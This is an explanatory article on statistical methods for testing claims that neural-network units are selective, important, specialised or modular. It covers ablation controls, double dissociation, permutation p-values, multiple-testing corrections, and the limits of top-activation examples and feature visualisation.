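# Statistical testing of claims about modularity and specialisation in neural networks

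## What is claimed when part of a network is called important, specialised or a module?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using weights that training has adjusted, and passes a new list to the next layer. The last layer outputs the answer, such as a label for an image or the next word of a sentence. Researchers who want to know how a network arrives at its answers usually begin with the components that produce these numbers. A component may be a neuron, a convolutional channel (a filter that an image network applies across the whole picture) or one coordinate of the list that a layer of a language model outputs. Any of these is called a *unit*, and the number it produces for a given input is its activation. Attention heads, which carry information from one word to another in a language model, are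 larger components and are not called units.

Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its answers, but nobody assigns jobs to the units, so researchers have to discover afterwards whether any division of labour has developed. They can record activations while the network processes different inputs. They can also ablate a unit, which means overriding its activity, most simply by holding it at zero, and observe what changes. Some papers call this a lesion, a word from neurology. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, lesioned groups of neurons in image classifiers by setting every weight into and out of each group to zero, and then measured the drop in accuracy on test images.

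Researchers use such evidence to conclude that a neuron detects something, that certain neurons are needed for grammar, or that a network has divided into modules. These conclusions contain four different claims, and researchers can easily measure one and report another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, lists this mismatch as one of four ways such research fails. In its example, a simple classifier can read a concept off a network's activations, and researchers present this as evidence that the network computes the concept.

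### Four claims and the evidence for each

A unit is selective if it responds more strongly to one kind of input than to others. Recordings of its activations are enough to show this. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) uses a typical procedure. It compares each unit's activations on grammatical sentences with those on ungrammatical counterparts, computes a Welch t-test (the difference between the two averages divided by its uncertainty, without assuming that both groups have the same spread), and keeps the 1% of units with the largest values. A procedure that picks units by contrasting their responses to two sets of inputs is called a localiser.

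A unit looks more selective on the data used to choose it than on new data, because some units rank highest partly by luck. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited claims of this sort in 17 language models. They measured selectivity as d′, the difference between two average responses divided by their spread. In a representative model, single neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the data used to select them and about 2 on new data. For several concepts, the d′ on new data was lower than the d′ for made-up concepts.

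Calling a unit or set of units important is a claim about how much performance falls when a researcher removes it. Testing the claim requires ablation and a control set of randomly drawn units, matched to the tested set in size and other respects, because removing several thousand units of any kind may do some harm. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 neurons related to grammatical categories among the 458,752 in a language model, disabled them, and counted how often the next predicted word changed category, for instance from noun to verb. The category changed in 41.2% of cases on average. Disabling equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons in each layer changed it in about 3.6%.

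Selectivity does not imply importance, since later layers may give a selective unit's output little weight, or other units may carry the same information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that ablating a unit can leave behaviour unchanged because other pathways compensate, so a small drop in performance does not show that the unit was unused.

A set of units is specialised if it matters much more to one task or kind of input than to others. The evidence is again ablation, but it must cover at least two tasks. The grammar study describes its neurons as functionally specialised, but it tested their ablation on only one task. Its random controls show that removing just any 5,228 neurons does not have the same effect. The chosen neurons might still serve everything the model does, in which case removing them would disrupt arithmetic and geography as well as grammatical categories.

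Recordings of activity also cannot replace that second ablation. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on 11 small cognitive tasks. They compared two tasks that share no computation, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with the tanh activation function, a smooth curve that levels off at both ends, 30% of units looked specialised by how much their activity varied in one task relative to the other. But ablating units assigned to each task on this basis damaged the other task enough to cancel out the selective effect, giving a separation score of 0.00.

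Calling part of a network a module is a larger claim, and the word has two senses. A structural module is a group of units strongly connected to one another and weakly to the rest. Researchers identify structural modules from the wiring alone, by treating the network as a graph and dividing it into clusters. A functional module is a group that does one separable job. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats functional modularity as very pronounced functional specialisation, but Hod and colleagues describe an ideal case with stricter conditions: each sub-task is necessary to the whole, one group alone carries it out, and that group does nothing else.

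Specialised units need not form a structural module. The grammar neurons are scattered across all 32 layers of their model, and the ablation did not test whether they connect mainly to one another. Structural modules need not be specialised either, as a controlled experiment shows. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two densely connected halves of 100 neurons each and varied the fraction p of possible connections between the halves. Each half received its own handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the two digits, depending on whether they had the same parity, so the halves needed to exchange only one bit and each could have specialised in its own digit.

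Béna and Goodman measured structure with Q, the share of connections that fall within groups minus the share expected if one rewired the network at random while keeping each neuron's number of connections. For this design

Q = ½ · (1 − p) / (1 + p),

which runs from 0, when every neuron connects to every other, to 0.5, when the halves are cut off from each other. They then measured specialisation in three ways: by retraining a narrow output stage to name one digit, by finding the 5% of weights most useful for one digit and counting how many lay in each half, and by checking whether a half's activity stayed the same when only the other digit changed. At Q = 0.35, which corresponds to about 18% of the possible cross-connections, all three showed little or no specialisation. On two of them it began to rise only above Q = 0.49. The network is tiny and the task artificial, but one clear case is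 enough to show that well-separated wiring does not guarantee separate jobs.

A network can also contain functional modules that do not correspond to any set of units. The activations of a layer can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit, and a task may depend on a direction diagonal to those axes, to which every unit contributes a little. Saha and colleagues searched for such directions in the tanh networks that had scored 0.00. After they rotated the axes, removing one group of directions damaged one task and mostly spared the other, giving a score of 0.37. A more flexible linear transformation raised the score to 0.47. Networks with softplus activations scored 0.59 with ordinary units. These results come from a recent preprint, and its ablations cover only the recurrent networks. For image and language models, the same team tested whether separate directions retrieve,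 for example, images of similar content or similar style. This is evidence about what information the directions carry, but not yet about whether the network needs it. Still, a failure to find specialised neurons is weak evidence that a network has no separable parts.

### Double dissociation

Suppose a network sorts photographs of animals (task 1) and of vehicles (task 2). A good test of specialisation would be to ablate set A, restore it and ablate set B, then repeat the procedure with control sets of the same size.

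| Units ablated | Loss on task 1 (percentage points) | Loss on task 2 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 30 | 2 |
| Set B | 2 | 30 |
| Control sets | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |

The first row alone is a single dissociation, since removing A hurts task 1 and spares task 2. The same result could also occur if both tasks depend on the same units and task 1 is simply harder, because damage to those units would then show up in task 1 first. The row therefore does not establish that A is the animal part of the network. The control sets do not rule out this alternative, because they show only that A matters more than random units do, which would also be true of a set that matters to every task.

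The second row makes it much less plausible that task 1 is merely more fragile than task 2. If it were, removing B, which lowers the task 2 score by thirty points, should lower the task 1 score by at least as much, but that score falls by only two. The full pattern, in which each ablation impairs the task that the other leaves mostly intact, is a double dissociation.

The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, according to Davies (2010), *Double Dissociation*. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch, which might mean only that sight is more vulnerable. Teuber therefore wanted a second lesion, elsewhere in the brain, that impaired touch but not sight. Two well-known patients, HM and KF, later showed this kind of pattern for memory. HM could repeat short strings of digits but could not retain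 new events, while KF could barely repeat two digits but retained new material normally.

The pattern has to cross over when we compare the two sets on each task (down the columns), as well as when we compare the two tasks for each set (along the rows). If removing A lowers scores by 10 points on task 1 and 2 on task 2, while removing B lowers them by 40 and 60, each set hurts a different task more, but B does more damage than A on both. A single shared resource could produce these figures if light damage to it barely affects task 2 but heavy damage affects task 2 severely. Davies, following the psychologist Tim Shallice, calls this a resource artefact. The results in the table above don't have this problem, because A does more damage than B on task 1 and less on task 2.

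Even a double dissociation does not prove that a network has separate modules. *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined a network that read both concrete and abstract words and had no part dedicated to either. *Commentary on Thomas* explains how the dissociation arises. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the recurrent connections (loops that feed a layer's output back into it) and relied less on the feed-forward ones. Cutting the feed-forward connections therefore impaired the reading of abstract words more, and cutting the recurrent connections impaired the reading of concrete words more.

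Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that the disagreement is largely one of terminology. In his simulations, networks without modules give only single dissociations between regular and irregular items, provided that the networks are large enough that no single neuron acts as a module and that the experimenter controls for how often each item occurs in training. Without the control for frequency, he too obtains a strong double dissociation from damage spread over a whole network. Plaut's two kinds of connection did have different functions, but it would be a mistake to label them "abstract" and "concrete". A double dissociation is good evidence that two sets of parts contribute differently to two tasks. Davies treats the further step to one module per task as an inference to the best explanation, which other explanations can defeat.

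Another objection is that a double dissociation can arise by chance. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, describe a network with a single mechanism that appears to show double dissociations, and argue that these are the tails of a bell curve. Anyone who damages a network in many random ways will find a few cases that spare task 1 and a few that spare task 2. Putting two of these extremes side by side produces a table like the one above, though usually with smaller numbers. To answer this objection, a researcher has to know what effects random damage has on the network.

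### Null distributions, p-values and effect sizes

The null hypothesis is that the claimed structure is absent. For the first row of the table, it might be that set A is no more important to task 1 than a random set of the same size. The null distribution is the collection of values the measured quantity takes when this hypothesis is true. Researchers can build it by drawing many control sets, ablating each one and recording the loss. For a claim about selectivity, they can use a permutation test, shuffling the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" among the sentences and recomputing the statistic each time.

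The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. (It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.) With B random draws, the Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (1 + number of null values at least as extreme as the observed one) / (B + 1).

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that published work in genetics often left out the two added ones. They are needed because, if the null hypothesis is true, the tested set is just one more random draw, so it is equally likely to hold any rank among the B + 1 values. The chance that it comes first is 1/(B + 1), the chance that it comes first or second is 2/(B + 1), and so on. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives an equivalent method, which is to include the original, unshuffled arrangement among the draws and take the plain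 proportion.

Suppose the researcher in the example drew 19 control sets and none of them reduced performance on task 1 as much as A did. Then p = (1 + 0)/(19 + 1) = 0.05. With 19 draws, a p-value can equal the usual 0.05 threshold but never fall below it, however large the effect. A p-value of 0.01 needs at least 99 draws, and one of 0.001 needs at least 999. Leaving out the ones added to the numerator and denominator would turn the 0.05 into zero, but it would also produce too many false positives. By Phipson and Smyth's formula, a researcher who uses 20 draws and the proportion without the added ones will reject a true null hypothesis 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time, at a threshold of 0.05.

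This p-value depends only on rank, so it does not measure magnitude. If A's loss had been 3.5 points instead of 30, it would still have exceeded all 19 control losses, and the p-value would still have been 0.05. An effect size measures magnitude. In the example, it could be A's loss minus the average control loss, or 30 − 2 = 28 points. Hod and colleagues use 2x/(x + μ), where x is the loss from the tested group and μ is the average loss from random groups. This measure runs from 0 to 2, with 1 meaning no difference, and set A would score 60/32, or about 1.9.

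Large samples create the opposite problem. A unit with a d′ of 0.1 hardly distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Shown one of each, it would respond more strongly to the grammatical one about 53 times in 100. Yet with 10,000 independent sentences of each kind, the t-statistic is about 7 and the p-value is roughly one in a trillion, so the difference is almost certainly real, though negligible for most purposes.

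### Testing many units at once

If each coordinate of a layer's output counts as a unit, a language model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer has 131,072 units. If none of them is selective and a researcher tests each at the 0.05 level, about 6,554 will still pass (131,072 × 0.05). Similarly, a localiser that keeps the top 1% returns 1,310 units whether or not any unit is selective. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a test on a copy of the language model BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05 without correction.

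Three corrections for multiple testing are common. With m tests and a threshold of 0.05, Bonferroni's method counts a result as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/m. This controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false positive among all the tests. Holm's method controls the same rate and is never stricter. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit and counts only the results before it as significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05·k/m, and counts the results with the k smallest p-values as significant. Its usual guarantee assumes that the tests are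 independent or depend on one another in certain positive ways.

Six invented p-values show how the limits differ:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

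Five results are significant without correction, one with Bonferroni, three with Holm and four with Benjamini-Hochberg. The appropriate method depends on the claim. A researcher who names one unit as a detector needs protection against any false positive, while one compiling a list of candidates for further study can tolerate a known proportion of false positives.

Monte Carlo tests need many random draws when p-values are corrected for multiple testing. For 131,072 units the Bonferroni limit is about 0.00000038, and a p-value that small requires at least 2,621,439 draws per unit. Leaving out the 1 added to the numerator and denominator of each p-value only hides a shortage of draws. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes, none of which differs between the groups, with 1,000 shuffles each. The plain proportion then gives about 30 p-values of exactly zero, which pass every correction.

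Hod and colleagues reduced the computation by comparing each group of neurons with only 19 random groups, so no single group could reach a p-value below 0.05. They then pooled the ranks of all the groups in a network and tested whether high ranks were more common than expected by chance. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to the pooled results. A significant result applies to the network's groups taken together and does not identify which groups are important.

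## Can a specialised neuron be recognised by looking at what activates it?

Researchers often describe a unit by finding inputs that activate it strongly and naming what those inputs have in common. If the ten photographs that activate a unit most all show lamps, they call it a "lamp detector". The label means that the unit responds selectively to lamps, not that it is important to the network.

Researchers usually find strongly activating inputs in one of two ways. They can run a large dataset through the network, sort the inputs by the unit's activation and inspect the top of the list. Or they can synthesise an image that activates the unit as much as possible, a technique known as feature visualisation. A program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, and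 repeats. If a(x) is the unit's activation for image x, the program is searching for

x* = argmax a(x),

the image at which a(x) is largest. The plain version of this search tends to produce noisy pictures, so researchers add constraints that favour smooth or natural-looking images. What the finished picture looks like therefore depends partly on the unit and partly on those constraints.

### What the top of the list leaves out

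Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 photographs, 1,000 of them of dogs, through an image classifier and inspects the 20 that activate one unit most. All 20 show dogs. The full record, which the researcher has not inspected, looks like this:

| | Unit active | Unit silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Other things | 300 | 8,700 | 9,000 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The unit responds to long, shaggy fur, which is found on some dogs but also on sheep, rugs and winter coats. The top 20 photographs are still evidence that its activity is related to dogs, because only one photograph in ten shows a dog, and an unrelated unit would almost never have dogs in all of its top 20. But the unit doesn't respond to 90% of dogs, so "dog detector" is a poor description of it.

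Precision and recall measure the problem. Precision is the share of activating inputs that fit the label, here 100/400, or 25%. Recall is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit, here 100/1,000, or 10%. Both depend on how high an activation has to be to count. By inspecting only the top 20 inputs, the researcher in effect sets a very high threshold, at which precision is 100% and recall is 2%, but the list shows only the precision.

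### Object detectors in image networks

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, reported that a network trained only to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and kitchens, had developed detectors for the objects in them. They took the 60 images that activated each unit most and asked raters to name what the critical part of each image showed. They counted a unit as an object detector if more than 75% of its images shared a label.

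In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared this standard with several other measures of selectivity. They recorded about 5,200 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier with 1,000 categories, using the 721,536 images it classified correctly. To approximate the original method, they took the 60 images that activated each unit most and found the largest share belonging to one category.

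One unit, fc6.1199, looked like an excellent detector of Monarch butterflies, with 59 Monarchs in its top 60. But the images included 1,241 Monarchs, so at that threshold the unit missed 95% of them. For 72 Monarchs its activation was exactly zero. Other measures gave very different impressions of the same unit:

| Measure | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in the top 60 | Share of the 60 most activating images that are Monarchs | 0.98 |
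| Mean-activity selectivity | (Monarch average − average of the rest) / (sum of the two averages) | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | Recall + share of other images below the threshold − 1, at the best threshold | 0.82 |
| Recall in the top 60 | Share of all Monarchs that are among the 60 most activating images | 0.05 |

Mean-activity selectivity is especially easy to score well on. It reaches 0.9 when a unit's average activation for one category is 19 times its average for everything else, and the second average is tiny because most images leave a unit like this one at zero. In one layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units scored above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The strictest continuous measure was the share of a category's images that activate a unit more than any image from another category does. Its highest value in the whole network was 0.08.

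The threshold used for informedness is lower and catches most of the Monarchs, but about 99% of the images above it are something else. Gale and colleagues treat this as a serious failure, but Monarchs make up only one image in about 580. A detector that caught every Monarch and responded to 1% of the other images would still be wrong about 85% of the time it responded. The unit does carry a good deal of information about Monarchs, although it misses nearly all of them at the high threshold.

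Gale and colleagues then examined three units in two later networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, that an automated method called Network Dissection had ranked as the best bus detectors. Network Dissection takes the area of an image where a unit is active and the area labelled as the object, divides their overlap by the total area the two cover, and accepts a score above 0.04. None of the three units reached the 75% standard, and one had no buses among its top 60 images.

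The paper concludes that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, but it acknowledges that this depends on how selective a unit must be to count as one. One standard it considers reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. A unit with a low score for "Monarch butterfly" may still respond reliably to something else, perhaps a texture or colour pattern that is common on butterflies and has no category of its own.

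Synthesised images also revealed few object detectors among hidden units. Participants looked at panels of 100 images synthesised for each unit and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of participants said yes for 59% of output units, which training assigns to categories, but for only 4% of units in the last convolutional layer and 3% in the fully connected layer after it. Even for those few hidden units, the object people named usually differed from the category of the image that activated the unit most.

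### How the choice of dataset changes the label

The inputs that activate a neuron most also depend on which inputs the researcher supplies. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a 2018 language model that represents each sentence as 768 numbers. They treated each number as a unit and inspected the sentences that activated it most.

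Unit 221 appeared to specialise in different things when the same model was given different collections of text. With questions from the website Quora, it appeared to respond to people asking what a song means. With Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. With sentences from novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

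To find out how common this was, the team judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a top ten or a random draw. The top-ten sets came from 25 randomly chosen units and 33 random directions, which are combinations of all 768 numbers with randomly drawn weights. The other 29 sets were random sentences. Two people judged each set.

| Sentences shown | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
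|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The judges were not simply imagining patterns, since they found far fewer in random sentences. The samples are small, but the difference between 80% and 14% is too large to be an accident of sampling. However, the judges found patterns as often for random directions as for units. A pattern in the sentences that most activate a unit is therefore poor evidence that training gave that particular unit a specialised role.

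Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places sentences with similar content close together, so the sentences furthest in any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster furthest in a given direction differs between collections. Unusual sentences contribute, but the illusion persisted after the team removed the most outlying 10%. The judges also varied in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

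Some meanings did carry over between collections. The team divided the sentences into five bands by a unit's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from band to band. This happened for 23% to 30% of unit–word pairs within a single collection, but for only about 2% in all four. A random ordering of the bands would produce a steady trend in one collection 1.7% of the time, so 2% in all four is far more than chance. Still, most of the apparent meaning in one collection was specific to that collection. Wu and colleagues' 2026 audit shows a related problem in newer language models, where selectivity fell on new data.

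### Can people predict what a unit will do?

If looking at examples helps people understand a unit, it should help them predict the unit's response to new inputs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet). Participants saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

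In the first experiment, ten participants were right 92% of the time when the references were photographs and 82% when they were synthesised images. Without references, they scored close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 91% and 72%. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference, their scores fell to 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthesised image. People familiar with image networks did no better than others, and channels chosen for their clarity were not significantly easier than random ones.

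So people do learn something from looking, and they learn more from ordinary photographs than from synthesised images. But Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best possible performance. They chose the two photographs from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, where the difference should be easiest to see.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) made the task harder in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, but first ran the easy version online with more than 1,900 participants and 767 units from nine image models. Participants scored about 80% with photographs as references. Most differences between models were not significant after Holm's correction, and the newest designs did worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest model in the comparison.

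For two of the models, they then kept the same reference images but drew the test photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations instead of from the extremes. Even the smallest change, to the 99th percentile, sharply reduced performance with reference photographs and brought performance with synthesised reference images close to chance. In the dog example, the 99th percentile is about the hundredth image on the list, well within the range where the unit is active.

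This test would be unfair if moderate and extreme activations came from two separate kinds of behaviour, because the references would then illustrate the wrong one. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations has a single peak and a smooth tail, which makes this unlikely. They also found that the units people predicted best in the easy version were not reliably predictable in the harder ones. A clear pattern in a unit's extreme activations is therefore weak evidence that someone understands the rest of its range.

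### Manipulated visualisations

Synthesised images can also mislead because a network may process them differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that exploit this. Suppose a network has one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts. Their method adds a new output unit, controlled by a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthesised images. When the input is a photograph, the classifier blocks the donut signal, so the new unit copies the feather unit. When the input is synthesised, the classifier blocks the feather signal, so the new unit copies the donut unit. Feature visualisation starts from noise, so the new unit copies the donut unit and the resulting image shows a donut, even though the new unit responds to feathers in every ordinary photograph.

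The team repeated this for the whole last layer of Inception V1 and could make its visualisations show whatever they chose, including the *Mona Lisa*. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needs no classifier, adds units that stay inactive for natural images but respond to the unusually strong patterns that feature visualisation creates. In ResNet-50, this method gave all 512 units in one layer nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy.

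These tricks require someone to tamper with the network, so they matter to an outside auditor who relies on the pictures but are little evidence about ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unmodified Inception V1. They took the synthesised image for an output category, such as cats, and compared the activations it caused in each layer with those caused by photographs of cats. A score of 1 means the activations were as similar as those for two photographs of the same category, and 0 means they were only as similar as those for photographs of different categories. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where the network processed the synthesised cat about as differently from a real cat as it would a photograph of an aeroplane. The similarity rose in the later layers. This check covers only the output units of one network, but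 those are the units whose preferred category is known with certainty.

The paper also proves a limit on what any such picture can guarantee. Suppose a unit's activation runs from 0 to 1, and someone knows exactly which inputs produce the minimum and the maximum. Guessing 0.5 for every other input can never be wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule has a better guarantee, even if one knows that the unit belongs to a neural network, because for any rule there is a possible unit with the same minimum and maximum for which the rule is wrong by at least 0.5 on some input. Knowing the extremes does not even guarantee that one can tell whether a new input's activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

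This worst-case result means that researchers have to test whether visualisations are reliable rather than assume it. It does not show that visualisations usually mislead, and Borowski's participants did learn something from them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it.

### Hypotheses and verdicts

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, apply the same distinction to the whole field. They argue that a vivid picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is accurate. Inspection by eye also lets researchers choose convenient examples and read their own expectations into ambiguous ones. A picture of one unit also encourages three assumptions that it cannot support: that the picture shows the unit's usual behaviour, that the unit handles a distinct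 part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network.

The first assumption can fail even when the synthesis works perfectly. Leavitt and Morcos use an example from Ferenc Huszár, in which a unit responds to random visual noise, like television static. The image that activates it most might be a plain grey square, because grey is the average of such noise, even though the unit's ordinary inputs look nothing like that.

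Their remedy is to turn an intuition into a claim that could be false. They start with the statement that selective neurons are "the foundation" of how a network functions, which is too vague for any result to contradict. A better version predicts that selective neurons exist, but finding some means little without knowing how many to expect by chance. Stronger versions predict the effect of ablating the neurons, and how the damage will compare with that from removing directions shared among many neurons.

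Researchers can do the same for a description of one unit. A researcher who writes "This unit likes dogs" has predicted almost nothing. A more precise version is "On new photographs, this unit's activation will exceed 5 for at least 80% of dogs and at most 1% of other images." The unit in the dog example would fail both conditions.

Defenders of looking at what activates a neuron reply that science often begins this way. Borowski and colleagues describe a "natural science" approach to neural networks, promoted by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and others, in which researchers study a network at length and make empirical claims that stand until someone falsifies them. Looking can also reveal concepts that nobody has labelled, which automated searches through labelled data cannot find. Even if no dataset has a label for shaggy fur, a person who sees that a neuron responds to dogs,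 sheep and rugs could suggest it.

Leavitt and Morcos agree that intuition is indispensable, so the dispute is mostly about what should follow it. A wrong hypothesis does little harm if it is then tested, but it can mislead when the examples that suggested it are also used as evidence for it, because those examples were bound to fit. Looking at what activates a neuron is a reasonable way to decide what to test, and the reply successfully defends that use.

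### How to test a description

A researcher who wants to test the label "dog" should first write down what counts as a dog and the activation threshold. The test inputs should have played no part in choosing the label and should preferably come from more than one source, since in the BERT study a neuron's apparent meaning in one dataset could be absent in another. Raters who don't know the activations should decide which inputs show dogs. The inputs should include many kinds of dogs, to reveal misses, and things that resemble dogs or share their texture, to reveal false alarms. The researcher can then calculate precision and recall from the same kind of table as before.

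An example from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why both numbers are necessary. A unit responds to pets. The test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the unit is active for the dogs and the cat. The last column below gives the intersection over union, the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either or both.

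| Description | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

"Animal" has perfect precision because everything that activates the unit is an animal, and "dog" has perfect recall because every dog activates it, but only the combined score singles out "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names precision and recall because they treat the description as a prediction of the unit's activity. Showing raters only the most activating inputs measures precision alone, so it does not lower the score of a description that is too broad. Another common combined score is F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The shaggy-fur unit's F1 for "dog" is 0.14.

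Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions by damaging the concept labels. One test removed half the labels at random, which made the concept too narrow, and the other added labels, which made it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five scores passed both tests: intersection over union, F1, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. The scores that failed included the rating of top examples, the difference between average activations, and correlation on a mixture of top and random examples. Passing both tests is a minimum requirement and does not prove that a score is reliable in other respects.

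*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) applies this lesson to human raters. It estimates the correlation between a description and the unit's activations across all inputs, rather than checking whether the description fits the top inputs. The correlation reflects both whether the description also fits weaker activations and whether inputs that match it reliably activate the unit.

Language models now write many of these descriptions and often grade them too, which adds new sources of error. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained a model, the explainer, to describe features of a language model's activations. A second language model acted as judge and compared each description with an existing label, which another model had written after seeing examples that activated the feature. The paper then examined the descriptions that the judge had scored as zero:

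| Source of the failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Poor original label | 43.5% |
| Explainer's description was wrong | 27% |
| Feature too rarely active to predict well | 18% |
| Judge rejected an acceptable description | 11% |

These percentages are shares of the failures, so they do not measure how often automated descriptions are wrong overall. They do show that the reference labels caused more of the apparent errors than the explainer did, and in some cases the explainer's description was better than the label it failed to match. A description can also get a perfect score by agreeing with a bad label. Comparing two descriptions shows only whether they agree, so to find out whether either is correct, a researcher has to compare it with the feature's activations on new inputs.

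## Do the most selective neurons matter most to the network?

Researchers have tested whether a unit that responds to one kind of input and little else matters more than a unit that responds a little to everything. They have mostly used image classifiers, measuring how selective each unit is and then how much worse the network performs without it. Their answers differed, largely because they measured the drop in performance in different ways.

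### The class selectivity index

Most of these studies use the mean-activity selectivity from the Monarch butterfly example, under the name class selectivity index. If μ_max is a unit's highest average activation for any class and μ_rest is its average across all the other classes, then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

For non-negative activations, the index ranges from 0, when a unit's average response is the same for every class, to 1, when only one class activates it.

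Suppose a unit's average activation is 6 for dogs, 3 for ships, 2 for cars and 1 for cats. The last three average 2, so the index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit with averages of 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 also scores 0.5, because the index doesn't depend on how active a unit is overall.

The index also gives higher scores to units that respond to a single class. In a network with ten classes, a unit whose average response is 6 for each of five animals and 0 for each of five vehicles separates the two groups perfectly but scores only 0.38.

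### Overall accuracy and single classes

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested three networks: a small one trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes of small photographs, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They held each unit's activity at zero in turn, although zero is not a neutral value, and recorded how much the error on test images rose. They compared this rise with the unit's selectivity using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when they are opposite and 0 when they are unrelated.

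In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted importance. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. The results were similar with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes.

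In the CIFAR-10 network, selectivity rose with depth, while ablation did the most damage in early layers. Pooling all the layers would therefore produce a negative correlation between selectivity and importance even if the two were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship and later layers showed none.

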